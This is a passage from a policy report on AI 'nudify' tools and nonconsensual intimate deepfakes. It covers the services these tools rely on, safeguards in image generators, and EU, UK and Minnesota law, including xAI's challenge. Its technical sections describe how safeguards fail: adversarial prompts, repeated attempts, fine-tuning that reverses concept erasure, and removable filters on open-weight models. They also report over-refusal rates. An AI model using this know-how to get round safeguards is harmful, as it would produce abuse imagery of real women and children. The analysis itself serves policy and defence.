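Operators and uploaders are much harder to find than the ordinary businesses they rely on. Ding and colleagues map the technologies involved and collect measurements of them by other investigators, including Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, and the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog.

| Service | What it gives the trade | Measurement | Measured by |
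|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and referral links | Customers | 34 nudify services had over 24 million visitors in September 2023 | Graphika |
| App stores | Easy installation and payment | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could undress a woman in a photograph | Tech Transparency Project |
| Search engines | A route to images and tools | Over 99% of Google searches for a public figure's name with the word "deepfake" led to a site hosting fakes on the first page | Oh |
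| Hosting and delivery | A working website | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites | Indicator |
| Sign-in | Quick registration | 53 of the 85 sites accepted a Google login | Indicator |
| Payment | Income | The trade was worth over $36 million | Indicator |
| Community forums | Instructions and promotion | 54 nudify services appeared in six Reddit communities | Medeiros and colleagues |

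The apps in the two stores had 705 million downloads in total, but this overstates the trade, because many presumably offer general photo editing and most of their users may never have used them to undress anyone. The $36 million is more informative. It is trivial to Amazon or Google, so they would lose almost nothing by refusing these customers. Finding them would cost more, because nudify sites are a tiny fraction of the websites these companies serve.

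Authorities have mostly asked companies to act against nudify tools rather than ordering them to. In August 2025, the 47 state attorneys general who wrote to search engines also asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay to actively look for sellers of these tools and refuse them service. No public figures show how many sellers have lost their accounts since. An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, published two months after the letters, found that Google, Bing and Yahoo all still led to nudify tools within the first 20 results, although some of its searches may have come before the letters.

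App stores have acted faster, usually in response to publicity. Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the Tech Transparency Project published its findings in January 2026. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes, NBC News reported in April. Such a threat may worry a company like xAI more than a regulator's letter, because Apple can act on it immediately and cut off xAI's access to new iPhone customers. But Apple doesn't have to explain how it decides which apps to allow, and Grok stayed in the store.

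Losing a supplier can close a site. MrDeepfakes shut down for good when an unnamed service provider withdrew, although activity on other sites then rose. A site that loses its host can hire another if it has kept its data, and one that loses card payments can ask for cryptocurrency, which will put off some customers. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that action against one service at a time is unlikely to be enough, and they recommend stricter rules for payment processors, model repositories and file-sharing services together. They studied forums and did not test a joint withdrawal, so the case for acting on all these services together is a reasonable inference from how easily users moved.

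The main argument against relying on private pressure is that it also restricts lawful activity. Civitai's ban covers political satire, historical figures and people who consented to a model of their likeness. Risk-averse payment companies may drop adult performers along with nudify sites, and a performer who loses her account has no regulator to appeal to. British law offers a slower alternative. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. The court may agree only if the order is proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm, and Ofcom does not expect to do this routinely.

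## Technical safeguards in image generators

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers, as xAI does with Grok, can choose the training images and alter the model after training. It can also check each prompt, any uploaded photograph and the finished image before the user receives it, and it can suspend the user's account. The provider of an open-weight model controls only what happens before release.

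### Leaving sexual images out of the training data

Image generators learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. A developer can use software to score how likely each picture is to be sexual and drop those above a threshold. Even with a strict threshold, *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) kept over 90% of the pictures in LAION-Pop, a public collection of this kind. Runway, a video-generator company, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it does not train on sexual content involving minors or adults. But developers seldom disclose what they trained on, so outsiders can rarely check such statements.

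Filters also miss some pictures. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) tested a version of the image model Stable Diffusion that its developer had retrained on filtered data, and found that it still produced some nudity.

An image generator can combine things that appeared only separately in its training data, so one trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce child abuse images without having been trained on any. Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to remove pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 ways of finding these pictures. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions in a training set of billions of images.

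They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the forbidden images, and had people judge the results. At most 12 attempts were enough to get such an image from a filtered model with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

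Creţu and colleagues measure protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a success rate of one in ten, 29 attempts give a 95% chance. A filter that cut the rate to one in a hundred would raise the number to 299, which would still take less than an hour at a few seconds per picture. Filtering can therefore make harmful pictures rare among ordinary users but do little to stop a persistent user.

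The filtered models also had trouble drawing related subjects, such as playgrounds, or young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or "mother". An earlier team had gone further and removed every picture of a person, and then could not get its model to draw people at all. That would prevent fake nudes, but few customers would want such a model. Removing only sexual pictures limits the model much less, though it is harder to do precisely. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is difficult to define.

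### Removing a concept from a trained model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to modify models after training. Concept removal, also called concept erasure, adjusts a model's parameters so that prompts for nudity no longer produce it, while trying to leave the model's other abilities intact. Some methods train the model further to steer it away from the unwanted concept. Others calculate new values for the parameters that connect words in the prompt with areas of the image.

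A common test runs a model on I2P, 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, and uses a program called NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the results. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections for an unmodified version of Stable Diffusion, 18 to 23 for recent removal methods, and 15 for its own method. However, the strictest setting of that method may also damage the model's handling of related subjects.

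Many of these prompts concern violence or other disturbing content rather than nudity, so they do not represent what a determined user would write. Methods do less well against prompts that researchers designed to bring the concept back. According to *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), some methods that withstand such prompts noticeably degrade other pictures and need a great deal of computing, while methods that need less computing are often unreliable. The paper proposes a method intended to avoid this trade-off.

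The result also depends on what counts as nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) tested its own method against two sets of adversarial prompts. An automatic detector classed 19.5% of the attempts in one set and 30.5% in the other as successful, but a check for recognisable explicit anatomy found no successes in either. The stricter definition is reasonable for measuring whether a model can still draw genitals, but less useful for judging harm to a real woman, because a picture that puts her in transparent underwear may not count as nudity. Many of the Grok images that caused the scandal in January showed people in bikinis.

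### Checking the request and the photograph

A hosted service, which runs the model for its users, can use software to check each prompt and refuse prohibited requests before generating anything. This works best for explicit language and famous names, which a provider can put on a list. The model has probably not seen enough pictures of a private person to depict her from her name alone. To make a fake of her, the user normally has to upload a photograph, so checking uploads protects private victims more than checking prompts does. Ding and Suresh point out that prompt filters do nothing about nudify tools to which the user submits only a photograph.

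A holiday snapshot and an instruction to change someone's outfit are each harmless alone, but together they may amount to a request for a fake nude. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document published with the company's image generator, describes analysing the uploaded picture and the prompt together to catch malicious edits.

A provider can also refuse photographs of people. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person and accepted no video uploads, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Such a restriction is easier to enforce than a rule about users' intentions, but it also stops people from animating pictures of their own families.

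Image generators can refuse many harmless requests. *OVERT* (2025) tested five image models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resembled them. The web version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had the highest refusal rate on the harmless prompts, 51.7%, and the highest rate of safe responses to the harmful ones, 82.5%. An open-weight model refused almost nothing in either group. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and newer filters that judge a whole request instead of reacting to single words should do better on both measures.

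### Checking the finished picture

The last check examines the generated image before the user sees it. It can catch nudity that the prompt didn't request, but only after the provider has paid for the computing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with 3,112 prompts that OpenAI wrote to produce prohibited images of all kinds. An automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The prompt check would have stopped 77.2% of these and the image check 87.3%. Together they would have stopped 96.1%, missing 27 images. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, they would have missed about 2.9%, which is close to the actual 3.9%, so a second layer adds a lot of protection.

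The service also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before generating an image. In that mode the checks missed 12.5% of the prohibited images, but the model produced far fewer of them. In either mode, a user would have received a prohibited image for slightly under 1% of these prompts.

| System | Test | Harmful content that got through | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
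| Sora 2, nudity with a real person's likeness | Part of a set of thousands of adversarial prompts | 1.60% of unsafe videos | 2.40% |
| Sora 2, other nudity | Same | 3.96% of unsafe videos | 3.80% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, standard mode | 3,112 adversarial prompts, all kinds of harm | 3.9% of violating images, or 0.87% of prompts | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode | 6,944 attempts with the same prompts | 12.5% of violating images, or 0.84% of attempts | Not given |
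| ChatGPT Images 2.5, two versions | Adversarial prompts for sexual content | 0.52% and 1.04% of prompts | Not given |

OpenAI found none of the differences in harmful images statistically significant, including the last row's apparent improvement on Images 2.0, which let through 2.07% on the same sexual prompts. The percentages fit a test of as few as 193 prompts, with one, two and four harmful images respectively. If the test was that small, the true rate for the better version could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%.

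A filter's average accuracy can also hide unequal protection between groups. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images and published its accuracy by group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. They credit OpenAI for disclosing this, since other makers publish nothing comparable. OpenAI's system cards for its image and video generators do not break down nudity results by group, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those filters protect Black women less well than white women.

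### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and one in a thousand seeks a fake nude of a real person. If its filters perform as Sora 2's did for nudity with a real person's likeness, they miss 1.6% of the 1,000 harmful requests and refuse 2.4% of the 999,000 harmless ones. Every day the service then delivers 16 harmful images and wrongly refuses about 24,000 requests. Both totals depend on the share of users who want fakes, which providers don't publish:

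| Requests seeking a fake nude | Harmful images delivered per day | Harmless requests refused per day | Harmless refusals for each fake stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 23,998 | 244 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 23,976 | 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 160 | 23,760 | 2.4 |

The refusal figures for harmless material are probably too high for ordinary use, because that material came from adversarial prompts in OpenAI's test. Most people ask for things like logos and birthday cards, which rarely look like nudity. The figures for harmful images that get through could be too low if abusers write better prompts than OpenAI's testers, or too high if most abusers give up after one refusal.

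A large provider handles far more than a million requests. People make four billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), or about 570 million a day. If one request in a thousand were harmful, Sora 2's error rates would lead to about 9,000 harmful images and nearly 14 million wrong refusals a day at that volume. These are not estimates of how OpenAI's service performs, but they show why a provider of that size needs much lower error rates.

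In the middle row of the table, the filter refuses 24 harmless requests for every fake it stops. That seems acceptable, because most people who are refused by mistake lose a minute and can rephrase, while a fake nude can harm a woman for years. Mistaken refusals are a bigger problem for people whose work often resembles what the filter looks for, such as medical illustrators or lingerie designers, who may find the tool almost useless.

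### Limits on accounts

An abuser can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of getting through, he would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 43 attempts. Suspending his account after five attempts would reduce that to about 8%. In practice attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a request tends to block the next, but a limit still stops him from improving his chances by persisting.

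Suspending people after one refusal would be a mistake. In the middle row of the table, only about 4% of the refused requests are harmful, so the provider would suspend about 24 innocent users for each abuser. Repeated refusals are better evidence, but the illustrator will also trigger the filter repeatedly, so a person should review the refusals before the provider closes an account.

OpenAI uses graduated penalties for people who look for child abuse images on ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a warning and a 24-hour pause, then longer restrictions for repeat offenders, and eventually account closure or a report to the authorities. At invideo AI, a company that tested OpenAI's new classifier, one flagged case in four led to a ban, which suggests that staff did not treat a flag as proof.

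Users can get around any account limit by opening another account. Providers can make this harder by requiring a payment card or proof of identity, but then they hold records linking real names to every request, and users without a card or documents lose access.

### Consent is not in the picture

A classifier can estimate, though imperfectly, whether a person looks like a child, but it cannot determine from an image whether an adult consented. An adult performer might generate a nude picture of herself to sell, and her former boyfriend might generate an identical one to humiliate her. A better classifier would not help, so the provider must either refuse a whole class of images or find out separately whether the person depicted agreed.

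If a provider refuses to generate sexual images, the amount of lawful use it blocks depends on how it defines the banned class. A ban on all nudity also excludes life drawing, sex education and adult performers' work. A ban on sexual images of real people still allows fictional ones, but the provider has to decide whether a face belongs to a real person, and a generated face may resemble a stranger by accident. The narrowest useful ban covers sexual edits of uploaded photographs of people. It is the easiest to apply, because the service has the original photograph, and it blocks little lawful use except by people who want such pictures of themselves. A provider that cannot verify consent has little justification for allowing these edits.

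When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control how others could use their likeness. Even then, it ran filters against non-consensual nudity. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes a later, weaker rule that let users upload photographs of other people after attesting that those people had consented. An attestation may deter careless users, and it gives the police evidence that a user lied, but it doesn't stop an abuser from falsely claiming consent. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*.

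Properly verifying consent for intimate images would be demanding. The provider would have to confirm that the person enrolling is the person in the photograph, probably with a live video of her face. It would also need to record what she agreed to, since agreeing to appear in a friend's birthday video is not agreeing to a nude, and let her change her mind. None of these checks would detect an abusive partner standing beside her while she enrols. The provider would also have to keep a register of faces showing who had permitted sexual images of themselves, which adds to the privacy risks of any face register. For a general-purpose service, refusing to generate such images is cheaper and safer. Verification makes more sense for a specialist adult service whose customers are the people shown.

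### Marks that trace an image

Providers also label what their systems produce. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, to pictures from Images 2.5. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Metadata often disappears when a website saves its own version of a picture, but a watermark lasts longer because it is part of the image.

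A victim can use these marks to show an employer that a picture is fake, and the provider may be able to use them to find and close the account that made it and pass the details to the police. But a mark does not stop anyone from making or posting the picture, which can humiliate her even if viewers know it is fake. A missing mark also doesn't prove that a picture is real, because many tools don't add one.

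### Models that others can download

A hosted image generator runs on the company's computers, where only the company can change the model and its filters. People who download an open-weight model have the parameters and any accompanying filter on their own machines, so they can alter the model or leave the filter out. The developer never sees their requests and cannot refuse them or cut off their access. The licence may forbid making fake nudes, but the developer has no practical way to find out whether they are doing so.

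*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed explicit pictures from the training data and filtered both prompts and results. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, with a licence and an easily disabled nudity filter. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate fakes of individuals, while versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing so. The generators differed in both training data and openness, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

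Only training-data filtering and concept removal can stay with a downloaded model, because they change its parameters. Both weaken if someone trains the model further. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show in *Erased but Recoverable* that concept removal can fade or reverse after the kind of training ordinary users do to teach a model a new style or subject. They propose removing the concept in parts of the network that later training tends to change, and leaving alone the parts it tends to preserve. The removal lasted longer in their experiments, but they tested ordinary adaptation unrelated to the removed concept, which is easier to withstand than a deliberate attempt to restore it. Creţu and colleagues found that further training on pictures of children cancelled almost all the protection from filtering, and that such training could succeed even against a perfect filter. They conclude that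 current methods of filtering out images of children give open-weight models no protection.

Kamachee and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that safeguards meaningfully reduce harm by making misuse harder, even when they cannot prevent it. This is compatible with the findings of Creţu and colleagues, who measured what a capable person can do, because added difficulty mainly deters people who are less skilled or less determined. But one skilled person can adapt a filtered model and share the result, which spares everyone else the effort.

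The safeguards that developers build in before release still matter because a few models supply most of this activity. Kamachee and colleagues counted mentions of ten popular families of open video models in Reddit communities. Two families accounted for about 86% of the mentions in the sexual communities, against about 40% in the general ones. They assume that sexual use in general is a fair guide to non-consensual use, which nobody has measured directly. If it is, a handful of developers could make fake videos noticeably harder to produce through their decisions about training data, which have to come before release.

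## Legal duties on the makers of image tools

Until recently, the companies that build image generators largely decided for themselves which safeguards to add. In 2026 the EU, the UK and Minnesota each passed a law that applies to the tool, whether or not anyone publishes what it makes. A general image service with good filters can comply with the EU's rules and probably falls outside the British offence. But in Minnesota it could owe a penalty for every fake that gets through, although a federal appeals court has put that law on hold.

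### The images covered by the EU's ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mostly simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It also adds two entries to the Act's list of banned AI practices (Article 5), one on intimate images made without consent and one on child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, and no court or regulator is known to have interpreted them yet.

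The first ban covers only images, video or audio of an identifiable person, so nudes of invented people fall outside it. The person's face, voice or body must also be depicted realistically, but the setting need not be, according to recital 12 in the Regulation's explanatory introduction. A lifelike nude of a politician riding a dragon would therefore be covered, unlike a cartoon of him. The US Take It Down Act probably would not cover the dragon picture, because the fakes it covers must pass for real.

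The material must show the person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity involving the person. The recital lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these, so the new ban would not cover most of the Grok pictures of women in bikinis. It also doesn't cover changes to an existing intimate picture unless they expose more of the person or alter the sexual activity. If someone uses AI to sharpen a leaked nude photograph or change its background, the victim has to rely on other laws.

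Consent must be explicit, informed and freely given, and it must cover the particular act of generating or altering an image. For example, a woman who sent her boyfriend a nude photograph has not consented to his making an artificial one of her.

The second ban, on tools that produce child sexual abuse material, applies regardless of consent. Its exception covers activity that national law allows, such as a police investigation. Recital 13 extends this exception to people who test whether a system complies. Without that extension, a company might break the ban by trying to make its own model produce such images, even if its aim was to prevent them.

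### When a provider breaks the ban

The AI Act's definition of a provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5* sets out beside the text, includes people who supply a system free of charge. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider of a general tool can also break it, but only if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable result.
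- The result is reproducible.
- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that someone reports.

After Grok, no provider of a photo-editing model can easily claim that this misuse was unforeseeable. The term "reproducible" is less clear. It presumably excludes a one-time failure, but a persistent user can reproduce even a rare filter failure.

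Most cases will depend on whether the safeguards are adequate. Recital 12's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The binding text is stricter and requires measures that "reliably prevent" it. OpenAI's filters missed between 1.6% and 3.9% of prohibited images in two of its tests, so no provider could comply if "reliably" meant "always". The recital's reading is more workable, and the word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider will need test results to show a regulator.

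The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for car advertisements does not break it, even if the generator produces a nude by accident. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour for personal reasons is not a deployer, and whether he has committed a crime depends on his country's law.

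Companies that break a ban in Article 5 of the AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The Act lets victims complain to a regulator but doesn't give them a right to compensation. To get compensation, they would have to sue under national privacy or image rights, which the Act preserves.

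National authorities will deal with most nudify apps. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms. It would therefore handle a case about Grok on X. The Commission already has an open investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, but recital 32 allows authorities to use information gathered under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission may have to ask X for the same documents twice.

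### Three tools under the EU's test

The ban applies most clearly to nudify apps, though finding the operator is the main obstacle to enforcing it. The AI Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from its advertising, so an operator that promises to undress people in photographs breaks the ban even if its terms of use forbid misuse or another company made the underlying model. A service that makes intimate images for consenting adults can operate lawfully, but under recital 12 it should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box for the user to tick is unlikely to meet that standard.

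Whether a general image service complies depends on how good its filters are and how it responds when they fail. A service that tests its filters, matches what its best competitors do and fixes the gaps that users report is likely to comply even if some fakes get through. Grok in early January would have been in a much weaker position, at least for the pictures that exposed intimate parts, because users got its images by typing a short public request and xAI had received warnings months before.

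These duties are harder to apply to open-weight models. If a developer releases an image model for anyone to download, and a stranger retrains it and offers the result as a nudify tool, the stranger becomes a provider in his own right, and the tool's purpose puts him in breach. However, the AI Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity. A free website that earns money from advertising would be covered, but a hobbyist who uploads a model that generates images of a classmate to a forum might not be.

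Whether the original developer is also in breach depends on how much the stranger had to change. Retraining a model on new pictures is probably a significant modification, while switching off an optional filter probably isn't. The Regulation doesn't settle what happens when one person makes the modification and thousands of others download it. Each of them gets a working tool with no technical effort, but the original developer did not make the modified version.

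The developer could also argue that it never supplied an AI system. The ban applies to systems, and under recital 97 of the original AI Act a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. This argument would be strong for a developer that published only the model's parameters. Still, the AI Act's open-source exemption does not extend to Article 5, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases when it explains which corrections are reasonable, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of these releases. Since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, a reasonable correction would probably mean improving the next version and no longer distributing the old one.

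### Criminal offences in the UK

In England and Wales, two offences that took effect on 6 February 2026 apply to users. It is a crime to intentionally create an image that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, if the person shown does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they do. It is also a crime to ask for such an image, even if nobody makes it. A reasonable excuse is a defence to both. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted to humiliate anyone or get sexual gratification. Making a fake nude can therefore be a crime even if the creator never shares it, which is not the case under the Take It Down Act. The definition is also wider than the EU's, because it includes breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear.

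The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence of making or supplying nudify tools. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, presented it to MPs in January as a way to stop companies from supplying tools designed to create intimate images without consent. This focus on design resembles the EU's rule on intended purpose. A general chatbot with poor filters would be hard to describe as designed for nudifying, so the offence probably would not cover its provider. The Act goes further on child sexual abuse material. Even possessing an image generator made or adapted to produce it is a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years.

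British police, like other authorities, will struggle to reach an anonymous operator abroad. The offence may be more useful against people in Britain who adapt a downloaded model to one woman's likeness and share it. They are easier to arrest, and they may fall outside the EU's ban because they do it as a hobby.

### Minnesota's ban

*Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes testimony that three women targeted by the same man gave to Minnesota's legislators in February. One said that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had also made fakes of over 80 other women. The memorandum also quotes another woman who did not learn for more than seven months that fakes of her were on pornography sites, where each drew hundreds of thousands of views. A removal deadline could not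 have helped her before she knew about them.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from nudifying images for users or letting users do it themselves. Nudifying means showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The law also bans advertising such tools, which would cover people who post referral links for nudify services.

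A victim can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money funds services for crime victims. The law has no exception for images that the person shown agreed to. It also has no exception for companies with good filters, so a company that let through one fake a day would risk penalties of up to $182.5 million a year.

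The ban doesn't apply if nudifying an image with the tool requires substantial technical or artistic skill. This protects conventional photo-editing software. It may also protect some open-weight models, but the exemption depends on the skill needed to control the output. Someone might need an afternoon to install a model and then only a short instruction to make each fake, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as skill.

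| | EU ban | UK offences | Minnesota ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify app | Banned unless it reliably collects consent | Crime to make or supply | Banned even with consent |
| General image service with good filters | Allowed if the safeguards are reasonable and adequate | Probably outside the tool offence | Penalty for each fake that gets through |
| Developer of an open-weight model that others adapt | Depends on how much they had to modify | Probably outside the tool offence | Unclear; depends on the skill a user needs |
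| Person who adapts the model and shares it as a nudify tool | Banned if the supply is commercial | Crime to make or supply | Banned unless using it takes skill |
| Private user | Not covered | Crime to create or request | Not covered |

### xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota

xAI, the maker of Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before Minnesota's AI "nudify" law took effect, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect. He refused again on 4 September because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. According to Gizmodo, he called the constitutional questions complex and did not decide them. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported a further refusal the next week.

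On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, sided with xAI and put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts normally grant such orders only to parties with a reasonable chance of winning, so this is a mildly bad sign for the state. The appeal was still under review in November, and no ruling was known by early December.

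The US Justice Department has also intervened. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no position on blocking Minnesota's ban, but argued that it goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok changed in Minnesota while the law was in force, before the September ruling. xAI had also told the court that it could switch off the image-editing feature selectively. This helps the state's case that compliance is possible, although switching off the whole feature also takes it away from people who use it to restore old family photographs.

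### Whether the bans cover too much

xAI's most persuasive complaint concerns the definition of an intimate part. Minnesota borrowed it from its sexual assault law, where it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. xAI argues that this covers shirtless men and people in swimwear, and its examples include a picture of two well-known politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The state replies that a swimmer who chooses to appear in a small swimsuit is in a different position from a clothed person whom software puts in one. That is a good answer for the women whom Grok users undressed, and it gives them protection that the EU's ban does not.

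Minnesota's law can penalize a business even when the person in the picture asked for the image. Suppose a shop's website lets a customer upload a photograph of herself in jeans to see how a bikini would look on her. The result realistically shows her inner thighs, which the original did not, so the shop has nudified her under the Minnesota definition and could owe up to $500,000. The state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera, but the customer can't photograph herself in a swimsuit she hasn't bought. Recital 12 of the EU Regulation, by contrast, expressly leaves room for try-on tools.

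A consent exception would solve this and bring the law closer to the EU's. But nudify operators could then use the excuse that users had promised they had permission. Requiring operators to prove consent, as the EU does, limits that problem.

Satire is harder to protect. Minnesota says its law exempts parody, because nobody would take a parody for fact. But viewers might well believe that the body in a realistic picture is the politician's, even if they know the scene is invented. The EU has no exception for satire either, so a realistic nude that mocks a minister is banned there. The loss to satire seems small, because satirists can still draw cartoons and, in Minnesota, edit photographs by hand.

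### Whether the tool is speech

An American court must decide whether a law restricts speech before it decides whether the law restricts too much. Minnesota argues that its law regulates what a tool can do, much as federal law bans devices for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted films. The state also argues that xAI can't assert its users' right to free expression, because xAI forbids them to nudify people and has sued some who got around its filters. xAI compares itself with parties that have won First Amendment cases, including a Minneapolis newspaper that overturned a state tax on ink and paper in 1983. The state replies that the newspaper was itself speaking, while xAI only provides software.

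The state will find it harder to show that the ban is content-neutral, because whether a tool breaks the law depends entirely on what the picture shows. A tool that swaps a woman's coat for another coat is not banned. If the court finds that the ban is content-based, it will probably apply strict scrutiny and ask whether a less restrictive law would work as well. Criminal laws against sharing intimate images have survived that test in several states, but they usually require proof of what the offender knew or intended.

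xAI names existing laws as less restrictive alternatives, including the Take It Down Act. In its memorandum, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office calls these "downstream fixes rather than upstream solutions", and compares them to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. For the law to work after an image exists, somebody has to see it, and the police have to identify the offender. More than half of victims don't know who made the images, according to testimony in the state's filing. The evidence on regenerated images supports the state here, since neither a removal nor a fingerprint match prevents the next fake.

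The state's other evidence is less convincing. It treats the 50,000 accounts xAI has suspended in 2026, and the 70,000 reports it has sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as proof that existing laws have failed. These numbers show that many people tried to misuse Grok, but not how many succeeded, because a company with better detection would also send more reports.

### Liability for what strangers do

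xAI also objects that it could be liable for an image it did not know about and had tried to prevent. TechSpot reports its example of a business whose users made 100,000 such images and which would face $50 billion in penalties. That is the maximum, and a judge could set far less. But a company can't plan around a judge's leniency, and the law gives it no way to be certain of complying except by removing the feature.

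The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1959, when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, reasoning that booksellers would then sell only the books they had inspected. The comparison is imperfect because Minnesota's penalties are civil and a company can check its outputs far more easily than a bookseller can read his stock. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects that the appeal may settle what an AI company must know before the law can hold it liable.

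Minnesota cites the Supreme Court's 2005 decision on Grokster, a file-sharing company, for the idea that pursuing the distributor of a tool may be the only practical remedy when countless users break the law. The Court did say that, but it held Grokster liable because the company had promoted its software for copyright infringement. It also left in place an earlier ruling that protected the makers of video recorders, which had many lawful uses. So the case supports strict rules for nudify apps much better than it supports strict rules for general image tools.

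The objection to holding developers liable for what strangers do with their models is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see or stop the misuse. Strict liability for every misuse would in practice end the open release of capable image models, including for research, art and small businesses that can't afford to train their own. The EU avoids this by judging what is reasonable for each release and by excluding misuse that requires significant modification of the model.

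But the same rule could leave a gap, because further training can undo a model's built-in safeguards. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that others use to make thousands of fakes. The EU would then have to act against whoever adapted the model, but many of these people are anonymous, and some are hobbyists, whom the ban may not cover. A stricter rule would cover the developer, but it wouldn't affect the capable models that people have already downloaded. For new releases, the EU's approach seems the better compromise, provided that regulators don't count an easily disabled filter as a safeguard.

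### Other American laws and suits

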